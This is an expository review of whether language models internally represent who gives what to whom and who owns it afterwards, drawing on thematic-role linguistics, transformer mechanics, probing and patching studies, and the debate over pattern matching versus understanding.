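# Whether language models internally represent who gives what to whom, and who owns it afterwards

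## What a transfer of ownership consists of, and where a model could represent it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. Given the sentence "Mary sold Tom the bike" and asked who owns the bike, any current model will answer Tom. The answer alone does not show how the model arrived at it. The model may represent the event internally, with Mary giving something up and Tom becoming an owner, or it may only continue familiar word patterns (the pattern-matching account). Interpretability research, which examines the internal workings of trained networks, has tools for telling these apart. These tools are of little use until we know what a representation of a sale would have to contain. Linguists and psychologists worked out most of this decades before language models existed.

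### Roles, and why grammar does not fix them

Mary, Tom and the bike each play a part in the sale, which linguists call an event role (also a thematic or semantic role). A transfer has three roles: the giver, who has the item before; the recipient, who has it after; and the item itself. Someone whose bike is stolen is also a giver in this sense. Levin (2019), in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*, traces attempts to list the roles back to the Sanskrit grammarian Pāṇini. Charles Fillmore gave the idea its modern form in the 1960s, with a short list of roles that belong to the event and stay the same however a speaker phrases it.

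English has many ways to report Mary's sale, and they scatter the participants over the sentence:

- Mary sold Tom the bike.
- Mary sold the bike to Tom.
- Tom was sold the bike by Mary.
- Tom bought the bike from Mary.

Mary is the giver in all of these sentences, but her name appears as the subject, after "by" and after "from". Tom is always the recipient, and he is sometimes the subject too. *A Semantic Exploration of Lexical Doublets* (Kathman, 1989) uses the term "lexical doublets" for pairs such as "sell" and "buy", which describe the same situation with the participants in different grammatical positions. The subject of "sell" is the giver and the subject of "buy" is the recipient, so no rule based on position alone can cover both. A rule based on vocabulary alone also fails, because "Mary sold Tom the bike" and "Tom sold Mary the bike" contain exactly the same words, which makes role-reversed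 pairs like this one good test material.

The link is looser still in other languages. In English, the person named directly after the verb can be the one who receives the thing ("I gave John an apple") but not the one who loses it, so "I took John an apple" cannot mean that I took an apple from John. The word-for-word equivalent in Mandarin does mean that, as *Linguistic and conceptual encoding of transfer events in English and Mandarin Chinese* explains. The same study sets out an analysis in which each person has two roles at once. Harry is the agent, the one who acts, both when he gives Ruby an apple and when he takes one from her, but the apple starts with him in the first case and ends with him in the second. So if researchers find that a language model represents who acts, they have not yet shown that it represents who gave.

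Agent and patient (the one acted on) are not sharply defined categories. David Dowty proposed in 1991 to treat them as clusters of properties that a verb's meaning guarantees. Acting on purpose, being sentient and causing a change in someone or something else count towards the agent cluster; undergoing a change and being causally affected count towards the patient cluster. The participant with the most agent properties becomes the subject, and if two participants have about equally many, either can. Levin's example of such a tie is "fear" and "frighten". Selling looks like another, since buyer and seller both act on purpose and each changes something for the other, and English has a verb for each point of view, "buy" and "sell". Dowty's lists don't include possession, and Levin reports that later linguists proposed adding a pair of possession properties to deal with "give".

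### The sale as a change of state

Roles say who took part. A sale also leaves the world different from how it was, and a simple notation captures the difference:

- Before: has(Mary, bike)
- After: has(Tom, bike) and not has(Mary, bike)

VerbNet, a lexicon of some 5,200 English verbs, represents verb meanings in much this way. For "I gave my dog a treat", *Semantic Representations for NLP Using VerbNet and the Generative Lexicon* (Brown, Bonn and colleagues, 2022) gives a sequence in which the speaker has the treat and the dog does not, a transfer occurs, and then the dog has the treat and the speaker does not. It also states that the transfer caused the change. The fact that the speaker no longer has the treat is easy to overlook, but it distinguishes giving from telling. When Carlos tells Stella about his vacation, Stella gains the information and Carlos keeps it. A system that only had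 the rule that the recipient ends up with the item would be right about Stella and Tom, but could not tell that Mary, unlike Carlos, has lost something. Asking about the giver is therefore often a more revealing test than asking about the recipient.

Gentner (1975), in *Evidence for the Psychological Reality of Semantic Components*, broke verbs of possession into similar parts. "I took some candy from the children" conveys that the children had candy, that the speaker had it later, that it passed from them to the speaker, and that the speaker made this happen. "Give" is used instead when the person who first has the object causes the transfer. Negation doesn't affect every part equally, since "I didn't take any candy from the children" normally still implies that the children had candy. Gentner also tested whether these parts show up in memory. Volunteers heard forty sentences, including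 sets such as Ida receiving a backpack, borrowing a tablecloth and ruining a drafting set. When they misremembered which object went with which verb, they confused "receive" and "borrow", which both involve a change of possession, far more often than they confused either with "ruin". Those confusions made up only 8% of all responses, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that people remembered the shared component and not merely the words.

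In *The Primitive ACTs of Conceptual Dependency*, Schank replaced individual verbs with about a dozen primitive acts that serve as building blocks for their meanings. One of them, ATRANS, is "the transfer of an abstract relationship such as possession, ownership or control". Giving is one ATRANS, while buying is two, one of money and one of the object in the opposite direction, each causing the other. Schank wanted sentences with the same meaning to end up in the same form in memory, whatever their wording. He proposed this for people and for the programs of the 1970s, but we can also test whether "Mary sold Tom the bike" and "Tom bought the bike from Mary" lead to the same internal state in a language model, or to different states that happen to produce the same answer.

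Two complications matter for any test. The "after" line is a strong default but not quite guaranteed, since one can say that Harry gave an apple to Ruby but she didn't take it. Also, has(Tom, bike) could mean that Tom possesses the bike, which is having or holding it, or that he owns it, which is having the right to it even while someone else holds it. Schank's definition covers both. Gentner used a single symbol for ownership but saw that it consists of smaller rights. If Sam has a kettle, he can use it and sell it, but if he has a rented apartment, he can only use it. Mary is the owner at the start of every case in the table. In the last row, Tom has borrowed the bike beforehand.

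| Event | Who holds the bike afterwards | Who owns the bike afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mary gives Tom the bike | Tom | Tom |
| Mary sells Tom the bike | Tom | Tom |
| Mary lends Tom the bike | Tom | Mary |
| Tom steals the bike from Mary | Tom | Mary |
| Tom returns the bike to Mary | Mary | Mary |

A model that tracked only who holds the bike would give the same answer for the first four rows. Even both columns together do not distinguish lending from stealing, or giving from selling. Distinguishing them requires what Gentner called obligation. A borrower has agreed to return the thing and a buyer has agreed to pay, but a thief has made no agreement. The table also shows an ordinary sale, in which the bike could already be Tom's while it stays in Mary's shed until Saturday.

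### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Inside a language model there is no line that reads has(Tom, bike). There are numbers, and any representation of the sale has to consist of them. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that begins by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer's work on the vectors $x$ as two additions:

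$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Each token has a residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to. Because the layers only add, researchers can split the final vector into the contributions of individual components.

Each layer usually has many attention heads, which copy information between tokens. For each token, a head scores every token it can read, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add transformed copies of what it reads to the current token's vector. One part of the head determines where it reads, and another determines what it copies. At "bike", a head might put most of its weight on "Tom" and copy over something that identifies him. Feed-forward neurons work on one token at a time, and each responds to a certain pattern in the token's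 vector by adding a certain vector to it. Attention is therefore the only way information about Mary can reach the vector for the bike, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains.

In most current language models, attention heads read only the current token and earlier ones. In the running example, the model has not yet read the verb when it processes "Mary". The vector there is the same whether Mary is about to sell a bike or steal one, so whatever marks her as the giver has to be at a later token. The roles are still open at "Tom", because the sentence could continue "to a rival club", which would make Tom the item. They are settled only at "bike". In "Tom bought the bike from Mary", however, the vector at "Mary" can carry the role. A researcher who looks for Mary's role at her name may find nothing, whether or not the model represents the sale.

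Networks appear to store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of vectors, so that a single neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. A model is therefore unlikely to have one neuron dedicated to ownership. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual way to separate the concepts, a sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network breaks a vector down into a small number of active directions, called features, each of which ideally represents one concept.

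### Decodable and used

The simplest way to look for ownership in these vectors is with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Researchers would run thousands of sentences about sales and loans through the model, record the vector at the last token in some layer, train the probe to identify the owner, and then test it on names and verbs that were not in the training data. If the probe succeeds, ownership is decodable at that point in the model, but the model may not use that information. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, in which researchers change an internal activation and check whether the output changes as predicted.

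Patching, one of the three main kinds of intervention, replaces an activation from one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes it as a way to locate the components that affect a prediction. For example, one could take the activation at "bike" from "Tom sold Mary the bike", insert it while the model processes "Mary sold Tom the bike", and see whether the answer to "Who owns the bike?" changes from Tom to Mary. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that results depend on the prompts, the contrast between them and the measure of success. Swapping the two names changes both word order and roles, while replacing "sold" with "lent" keeps the names in place and changes only the owner.

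Steering pushes an activation along a chosen direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known case, in which Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet and held its activation at ten times the normal maximum. When a user asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Ablation removes something, such as a direction, a component or a single attention link, to see what stops working.

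Probes can decode information that a model does not use, and this is clearest in tasks where researchers know in advance what the model needs. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small transformers, with two layers of one head each, to close nested brackets in the right order. To pick the next closing bracket, a model needs to find the most recent bracket still open. Probes could also read how deeply nested the current position was and how far apart brackets lay in the nesting structure. Removing the depth direction did not lower accuracy in the harder versions of the task, although the probe's readings correlated at about 0.67 with the true depth. Cutting the one attention link to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, against about one point for a random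 link. Patching gave a consistent result, with recovery going from nothing to complete at the second layer's attention step. However, further interventions suggested that depth and distance help direct that attention link. These models are also far simpler than one that can answer questions about who owns a bike.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a full-sized model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. They trained their attention on a probe that reads whether the model treats a statement as true, and compared the features the probe relied on with those that affected the model's own true-or-false answer. The two sets overlapped by only about 12%. Removing shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, while removing probe-only features flipped 6% and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used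 to choose the features, the difference shrank to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only ones, so the evidence that shared features matter more is stronger than the evidence for how much more.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a 2025 study of image models that count objects, reports the opposite mismatch, in which patching some middle-layer activations changed the count even though probes recovered little from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a representation. Beckmann and Queloz, drawing on recent work in philosophy, set a standard that suits ownership well: an internal state represents something only if it helps cause the relevant behaviour in a way that explains why the model succeeds.

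### Five abilities under one name

Representing a transfer involves several abilities, and a model could have some of them without the rest. One is assigning roles, which means working out that Mary is the giver, Tom the recipient and the bike the item, whatever verb and word order the writer chose. Another is binding, which means internally linking each item to its holder. Binding matters little when there is only one item, but if Anna also sells Paul a car, a model could represent both recipients and both vehicles and still link Tom to the car.

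Suppose Tom then sells the bike to Anna. The model needs a state update, a change in who has what, and must answer from the new link even though the old one is still in the text. Beckmann and Queloz count this tracking as part of what they call state-of-the-world understanding, one level above having concepts such as "bike" or "owner". Telling ownership from possession is a further step, and a model could fail at it while following every handover correctly. If Anna lends the bike to Paul, he possesses it, but she still owns it and can sell it.

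Foreseeing effects means working out the "after" line before anyone acts. A model clearing out Mary's garage for her needs to do this before it lists the bike for sale, because once Tom has bought it, Mary cannot simply take it back.

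## What pattern matching alone could explain

A model could answer most ordinary questions about who owns what without any of these abilities, if the wording of a text usually reveals the answer. People defend two versions of this pattern-matching account, which are easy to confuse. One is about what any system trained only on text could learn, and the other is about how particular models arrive at particular answers. Only the second leads to experiments with sentences about Mary and Tom.

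### The argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the best-known case that text alone is not enough to learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which concerns something outside language. A language model is trained only on form, the text itself. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and then cuts in and poses as one of the speakers. It can keep up small talk. But when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult, it can only reply the way people usually reply to such messages, because it has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with anything. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help. Bender and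 Koller also imagine asking a model to run a program after training it on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs. Nothing in that code explains what running a program involves.

Theories that tie meaning to things in the world have trouble with ownership, because nothing visible happens to a bike when Tom buys it and leaves it in Mary's shed. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, make a similar point about treaties, which stay valid if someone destroys the paper. They argue that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its role among other concepts, as "postage stamp" does from "payment", "letter" and "delivery". By that reasoning, the meaning of "own" would depend on "sell", "lend" and "steal", and text contains plenty of information about how those relate. Researchers would then have to study how a model's internal states relate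 to each other to determine what "own" means in that model, because its training data alone would not settle the question.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the words in training text have histories that lead back to real things, and that this may be enough for a model's words to refer to those things. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that borrowing a word's reference this way requires an intention to use the word as others do.

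The Java example is easier to study. Real code contains unit tests, in which programmers assert what the code should produce, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3". Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn from these, but count them as partial grounding rather than pure form. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) proves that assertions are enough to work out which expressions are equivalent, provided that each expression has the same value wherever it occurs. It also constructs languages in which values depend on context and no finite number of assertions is enough. Text about property also depends on context in this way, since "the owner of the bike" is Mary before the sale and Tom after it. But the proof concerns perfect learning of a whole class of languages, so it doesn't show how well a real model does on ordinary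 cases.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer on half a million random programs that steer a robot around a grid. Five pairs of starting and final grids preceded each program, but the text never showed the states in between. The trained model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new specifications. Partway through a program, a small probe could recover from the model's internal states the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle, with an average accuracy of about 79%. Bender and Koller could reply that the grids supply the inputs and outputs that their Java model lacked. Even so, the model learned to encode the intermediate states, and tracking a bike's owner through several sales requires a similar ability.

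Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, give the newest version of the limit. They write the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning $M$ that remains after reading an utterance $U$ as

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even with the context $C$. The second is the uncertainty that a model can remove only by using the context, however much text it has seen. Mandarin speakers often drop pronouns, and in a large set of television subtitles this limits accuracy at recovering the intended pronoun to about 93%. The six models tested scored below that limit, and only slightly above the 85% achieved by copying the pronoun when there is one and guessing "I" otherwise. Similarly, "Sold it to him yesterday" leaves the seller unspecified. The limit matters little for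 identifying roles when the sentence names everyone involved, as in "Mary sold Tom the bike".

Bender and Koller hardly dispute that models could learn roles. They say models could perhaps learn graphs of the semantic relations within a sentence from form alone, and they cite probing evidence that models had already learned the main role types. But they deny that this amounts to meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticizes later papers for often citing their argument as if it were a finding about how well specific models perform. Their argument also covers only systems trained purely on form, and as Cheng and Cotterell point out, the most capable models are no longer trained that way.

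### Guessing roles from the surface

A model can often guess who gave and who received from simple cues in ordinary sentences. In "The librarian lent the student a novel", the nouns are enough, since librarians lend to students far more often than the reverse. In many other sentences, a model can use word order and small words like "by" and "from". For example, one rule for finding the giver is to take the person named after "by" or "from", or the first person named if there is none. This rule correctly picks Mary in "Mary sold Tom the bike", "Tom was sold the bike by Mary" and "Tom bought the bike from Mary", and it still works if the names are swapped. But it ignores the verb, so it wrongly picks Tom as the giver in "The bike was bought by Tom" and "Tom bought Mary's bike".

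In the strongest version of the pattern-matching account, a model could have learned thousands of rules, rather than one, from trillions of words of training. Each rule would be tied to particular verbs and phrases, and would handle cases where others fail. A long run of correct answers would then be weak evidence against the account.

If pattern matching alone explains a model's answers, accuracy should drop when a sentence describes the less likely direction of transfer ("The student lent the librarian a novel") and when the usual cue words are missing. The errors should also follow the cues, so a model that relies on "by" to identify the seller should wrongly name Tom in "The bike was bought by Tom". The model should either have no internal state that marks the giver in the same way for "sell", "buy" and the passive, or have one that can be changed without affecting the answer.

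Older models failed this way on other tasks. Bender and Koller cite two experiments from 2019 on BERT, an early Google language model. BERT did surprisingly well at judging arguments, but it fell to chance when Niven and Kao added negated examples so that telltale words no longer predicted the answer. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT relied on shared wording to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it did significantly worse than chance when they made the overlap misleading. BERT is far behind current models, so its scores don't carry over to them, but the same method can be used to test them.

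### Completing a sentence about giving

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one such shortcut in detail in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the recipient (grammatically, the indirect object). Across 100,000 prompts of this kind, the model scored the recipient's name above the giver's 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for the same model, so the figure evidently depends on the prompts and the scoring.

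To find the components responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. They replaced the signal passing from one component to another with the corresponding signal from a prompt about three unrelated names, and checked how much the answer suffered. This led them to a circuit, a set of 26 cooperating heads, which works in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads look back to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where.
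2. At the final "to", other heads pick up this record and steer later heads away from both occurrences of "John".
3. The later heads attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

None of these steps depends on giving. The attention heads that detect duplicates also do so in strings of random tokens. Two of the fifteen sentence templates end in "said to", which doesn't involve transferring an object. If the sentence ended in "John took a drink from", the same steps would again produce "Mary", although she would now be the giver. The circuit selects the name that the text has not repeated, which in these prompts is always the recipient's.

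Most of the signal in the second step is not even about John. By patching in signals from altered prompts, Wang and colleagues found that the gap between Mary's score and John's is roughly

$$2.31\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 if the signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. So the place where "John" first stood matters more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals reversed, the model favoured John nearly as strongly as it had favoured Mary.

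If the model relies on repetition, repeating Mary's name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then ranked the giver above the recipient 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. Mary's good day would not affect the answer of a reader who understood that John was giving something away.

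The model was still right about three times in four, and Wang and colleagues don't fully understand what it does on these texts. Their circuit reproduces 87% of the normal score gap, but they found sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently. They also left the feed-forward layers mostly unexamined. The study shows that a model can complete a sentence about giving by a method that doesn't depend on giving, but not that GPT-2 small, let alone current models, has no representation of giving.

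Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, describes later work by Merullo and colleagues, who found the same circuit in a larger GPT-2 model, with some of its parts also used in a task about the colours of objects. Boleda takes this reuse as a sign of quite abstract linguistic knowledge. But it also suggests that the shared parts don't represent roles, since components that help with both drinks and colours are unlikely to represent recipients.

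### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

A probe trained to read the giver from the model's activations could succeed even if the model doesn't represent roles. By the token "bike", attention may have brought both names, their order and the verb into the activation vector, and a flexible enough probe could work out the giver from these by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The model cannot have learned them, so success on this control task shows how much the probe can memorise. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When they probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of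 speech, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe, which can only weight and add up the numbers in the vector, scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The linear probe's accuracy on the real task is therefore much better evidence about the model.

They also probed a network whose context-reading layers had never been trained. The linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy there and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. This suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied largely on recognising individual words. Accuracy alone would have implied that training added almost no information about parts of speech to ELMo's second layer.

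Random labels for words would be a poor control for roles, however, because the likely shortcut is position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem by giving all states at the same position one random label. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds the strongest classifier one can build from surface features. For Mary's sale, a role probe would have to beat a classifier that uses only word order and prepositions. Control tasks can also make a probe look worse than it is. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that appeared highly selective by other measures scored 74.48% on random labels, which casts doubt on the assumption that such scores can only be due to the probe.

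Jin and Rinard used a more demanding control with their robot. If the model's states recorded only the program text, a new probe should learn altered rules for what the commands do about as easily as the real ones. Probes trained on altered rules did worse. The same control could test for ownership, using an invented rule under which giving transfers ownership as usual but selling leaves the seller as owner. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) adds the condition that the altered rules must be at least as easy to learn as the real ones, since otherwise the probes may do worse only because the altered rules are harder.

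Finally, a probe needs to be tested on data unlike its training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for detecting malicious requests in Google's Gemma-3-4b were 99.2% accurate on familiar data but 33.1% accurate on a new dataset. A probe for identifying givers that was trained only on "sell" and "give" should therefore be tested on "inherit" and "confiscate", as well as on new names and sentence structures.

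### What each test rules out

The tests below run roughly from easiest to hardest to pass. The first three apply both to a model's answers and to probes.

| Test | What success rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Role-reversed pairs | Guessing from vocabulary or plausibility | Rules about word order and cue words |
| New constructions | Rules tied to familiar sentence patterns | Rules tied to familiar names and items |
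| New participants | Memorised links between names, items and roles | Information that the model holds but does not use |
| Interventions | Information that plays no part in the answer | A stand-in that merely coincides with the role |
| Predicted failures | Explanations fitted only to known successes | Other routes to the same answer |

Reversed pairs are most useful when both participants could plausibly fill either role. Linguists call such sentences reversible. But the rule about "by" and "from" easily gets these pairs right, so tests also need constructions in which those cues give the wrong answer. Few English constructions are new to a model trained on trillions of words, and one way around this is to use made-up verbs.

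Models can fail far more often on cases chosen to make them fail than on typical ones. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small transformers on lists of chess moves, then played against them using only legal moves. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent chose the moves that were most likely according to the model's own probabilities, and in 97% when its opponent looked for moves likely to cause an illegal reply. They also trained probes to read the position of the pieces, but in most of the models, what the probes read had no causal role in choosing the next move.

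Changing a model's answer by intervening on its internal signals doesn't prove that those signals represent roles. When Wang and colleagues reversed the signals for which name was repeated in GPT-2 small, the answer switched from Mary to John, as it would if they had changed who the recipient was. An intervention on a role should therefore also work in sentences where a simpler cue, such as repetition, doesn't match the role. It should also change the answers to related questions, such as who was paid and who can now sell the bike.

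Predicting failures that nobody has yet observed helps test an explanation. The failure predicted when Mary is mentioned repeatedly is one example, and researchers have made similar predictions from how a model represents that someone no longer has an item.

### Whether the choice is a real one

To repair the rule about "by" and "from", someone would have to distinguish "buy" from "sell", group "receive" and "inherit" with "buy", and allow for "Mary's bike". Every question about the sale would need the same repairs, including questions about who has the bike, who was paid and who could sell it now. At some point it is simpler to work out the giver once and use the result for all the questions. A model that did this would still be matching patterns, but they would be patterns over roles. By Beckmann and Queloz's standard, the stored result would represent the giver, because it would help cause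 the right answers in a way that explains why they are right.

People also use patterns of form. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people extended a made-up verb using the link between active and passive sentences, even when they attached no meaning to the verb. Language models behaved quite differently. Reliance on form is therefore a poor sign that a person or model fails to understand.

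"Pattern matching or understanding" is thus not a good question to ask about a whole model. Bender and Koller could argue that even a perfect representation of roles isn't meaning unless something connects it to the world, and no experiment with sentences about Mary and Tom would refute them. The distinction does apply to particular mechanisms, though. A mechanism that finds the unrepeated name differs in kind from one that finds the recipient. Even if it worked for every name in every language, it would not represent who ends up with the drink.

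A model may also have both mechanisms. In the sentence about the store, the repeated name is such an easy cue that a model might not need to represent the recipient, even if it can. Finding the shortcut there is therefore weak evidence about how the same model handles "Tom bought Mary's bike".

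## How a model works out who gave and who received

Most research on how models assign roles uses events simpler than a sale. In these events an agent does something to a patient, such as a lawyer saving an author or one person pushing another. Sentences about them pose much of the same problem as "Mary sold Tom the bike", because a model has to combine the order of the names with the verb and any passive marking. But nobody gives anything in them, so they cannot show whether a model distinguishes acting from giving.

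### Expecting the right verb

The words a model expects can reveal something about roles before anyone asks it a question. Waitresses usually serve customers, so "served" is a likely next word after "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress" and an unlikely one after "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer". Both beginnings contain the same words, so a model that expects "served" equally strongly after each is not using the roles. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, ran this test on seven models from 2018 and 2019, all versions of GPT-2, BERT or RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). They measured how unexpected a verb was by its surprisal:

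$$S = -\log_2 P(\text{verb} \mid \text{context})$$

One extra unit of surprisal means that the model gives the verb half the probability.

Swapping the roles raised surprisal less than replacing a noun did, for example by changing "which illustrator the author had hired" to "which readers the author had hired". In GPT-2 small, swapping had no clear effect. The pattern-matching account predicts this result, because knowing which words tend to occur together is enough to tell that authors rarely hire readers. People first react in a similar way. A brain response to unexpected words barely differs between the two waitress sentences, and the roles affect people's expectations only after a delay.

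The models differed from people on pairs like "The hearty meal was devoured" and "The hearty meal was devouring". People's early brain response again hardly changed with the reversal, but every model showed a larger effect than in the other conditions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models do not use one process for both kinds of reversal, whereas people seem to. "Meal was devouring" is also a very rare sequence of words, so the models may have shown the larger effect without using roles at all.

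GPT-2 small's failure with the waitress does not seem to come from confusing the two nouns. At "served", one of its attention heads put 53% of its weight on the subject and 18% or 19% on the object, whichever noun was the subject. But the subject comes right before the verb in these sentences, so the head may just attend to the nearest noun. The head's output at "served" also can't help the model predict that word, because GPT-2 reads the verb only after predicting it. A probe on the model's vector at the verb did little better than chance at telling plausible verbs from implausible ones, while the same kind of probe reached 80% to 90% in the large version of RoBERTa.

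### Asking for the roles directly

Researchers can ask larger models directly who played which role. In *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to label participants with their roles in PropBank, which lists numbered roles for each verb. ARG0 is usually the agent and ARG1 usually the patient, while the meaning of the higher numbers varies by verb. On a collection with 44,609 labelled participants, GPT-4o was right 87.9% of the time when it labelled one participant per prompt, and 93.6% when it labelled everyone in the event together. Most of the gain came from agents, where accuracy rose from 78.9% to 95.0%. Spaulding and colleagues suggest that seeing all the participants keeps the model from naming two agents, though they did not test this. That explanation would fit Dowty's theory, which compares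 the participants with each other.

Small open models did much worse than GPT-4o. On a separate set of 1,054 participants, again one per prompt, GPT-4o scored 87.0%, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 61.0%, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 39.2%, barely above the random baseline of 36.9%. GPT-4o's mistakes suggest that it still partly relies on a shortcut, treating the grammatical subject as the agent. Half of the patients it mislabelled in this set were grammatical subjects, as in "They would break", where "they" are wineskins and the model called them the agent. The same shortcut would fail on "The bike sold quickly", where the subject is the item sold.

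Spaulding and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about the properties behind the labels. Of the participants it said had instigated the event, it labelled 90.5% as ARG0 and 6.0% as ARG1. They take this as evidence that the model encodes event roles much as Dowty's theory describes them. But GPT-4o wrote both judgements in the same answer, so it could have made one match the other.

More recent models still vary a great deal in how well they identify who performs an action. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested eight open models that accept both images and text. In the text-only part, a model reads a sentence about two people in coloured shirts, like "Blue is pushed by red", and chooses which of them performs the action. On English passives, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly only 16.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so it usually named whoever came first. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B and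 InternVL3.5-38B made no mistakes on sentences that put the person acted on first, in English or any of the five other languages.

The smaller model's failure on the English passives is odd, however, because Qwen3-VL-8B was perfect on the equivalent sentences in Japanese, Turkish and Korean, and did much better on the English ones when asked whether they matched a picture. A low score on only 24 English sentences, with one form of question, is weak evidence that a model cannot work out the roles. Larger models aren't always reliable either, since Qwen2.5-VL-32B got every English passive right but only 36.4% of the German sentences that put the patient first.

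Nested clauses make role questions very hard for people, but not for the strongest models. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested 31 models and human volunteers on sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". When asked in effect whom the student liked, GPT-5 was right 98% of the time and people 32.3%. The volunteers saw each word for less than half a second and had five seconds to answer, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary reading. A model could also answer correctly with a local rule, by picking the noun right before "that the student liked".

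GPT-5 did much worse on sentences that are easy to misread at first. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer seems to be what the man hunted until the reader reaches "ran", which needs a subject. When asked whether the man hunted the deer, GPT-5 gave the expected "no" only 32% of the time at low reasoning effort, but 87% at high effort. Models can face the same problem at "Mary sold Tom", because Tom could be either the buyer or the thing sold.

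### Probes on ordinary text

The better models' answers show that they aren't using simple shortcuts such as always naming the first person. But they could still be using the rule about "by" and "from", or one of a few thousand rules like it, so researchers also check whether the models' vectors encode who gave and who received.

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method called edge probing. The probe receives a model's vectors for two parts of a sentence, such as the verb and one participant, and predicts the relation between them. It has no other input, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors. For PropBank's numbered roles, a probe on the large version of BERT reached an F1 score of 94.6. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and wrong labels.) A probe that received BERT's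 vectors for the words out of context scored 76.3. Context therefore added about 18 points, but the words alone were enough to predict most of the roles correctly.

Even context helped mostly through nearby words. Tenney and colleagues gave another probe the out-of-context vectors plus those of the two words on either side, and it achieved 80% to 90% of the performance of ELMo, the 2018 language model, on numbered roles. They also probed for graded properties like those in Dowty's theory, such as whether a participant is aware of the event or changes state. On these, ELMo's full vectors improved on the word-only baseline by only one to five points. One likely reason is that these properties are often predictable from the word alone, as awareness is for "boy" and "rock".

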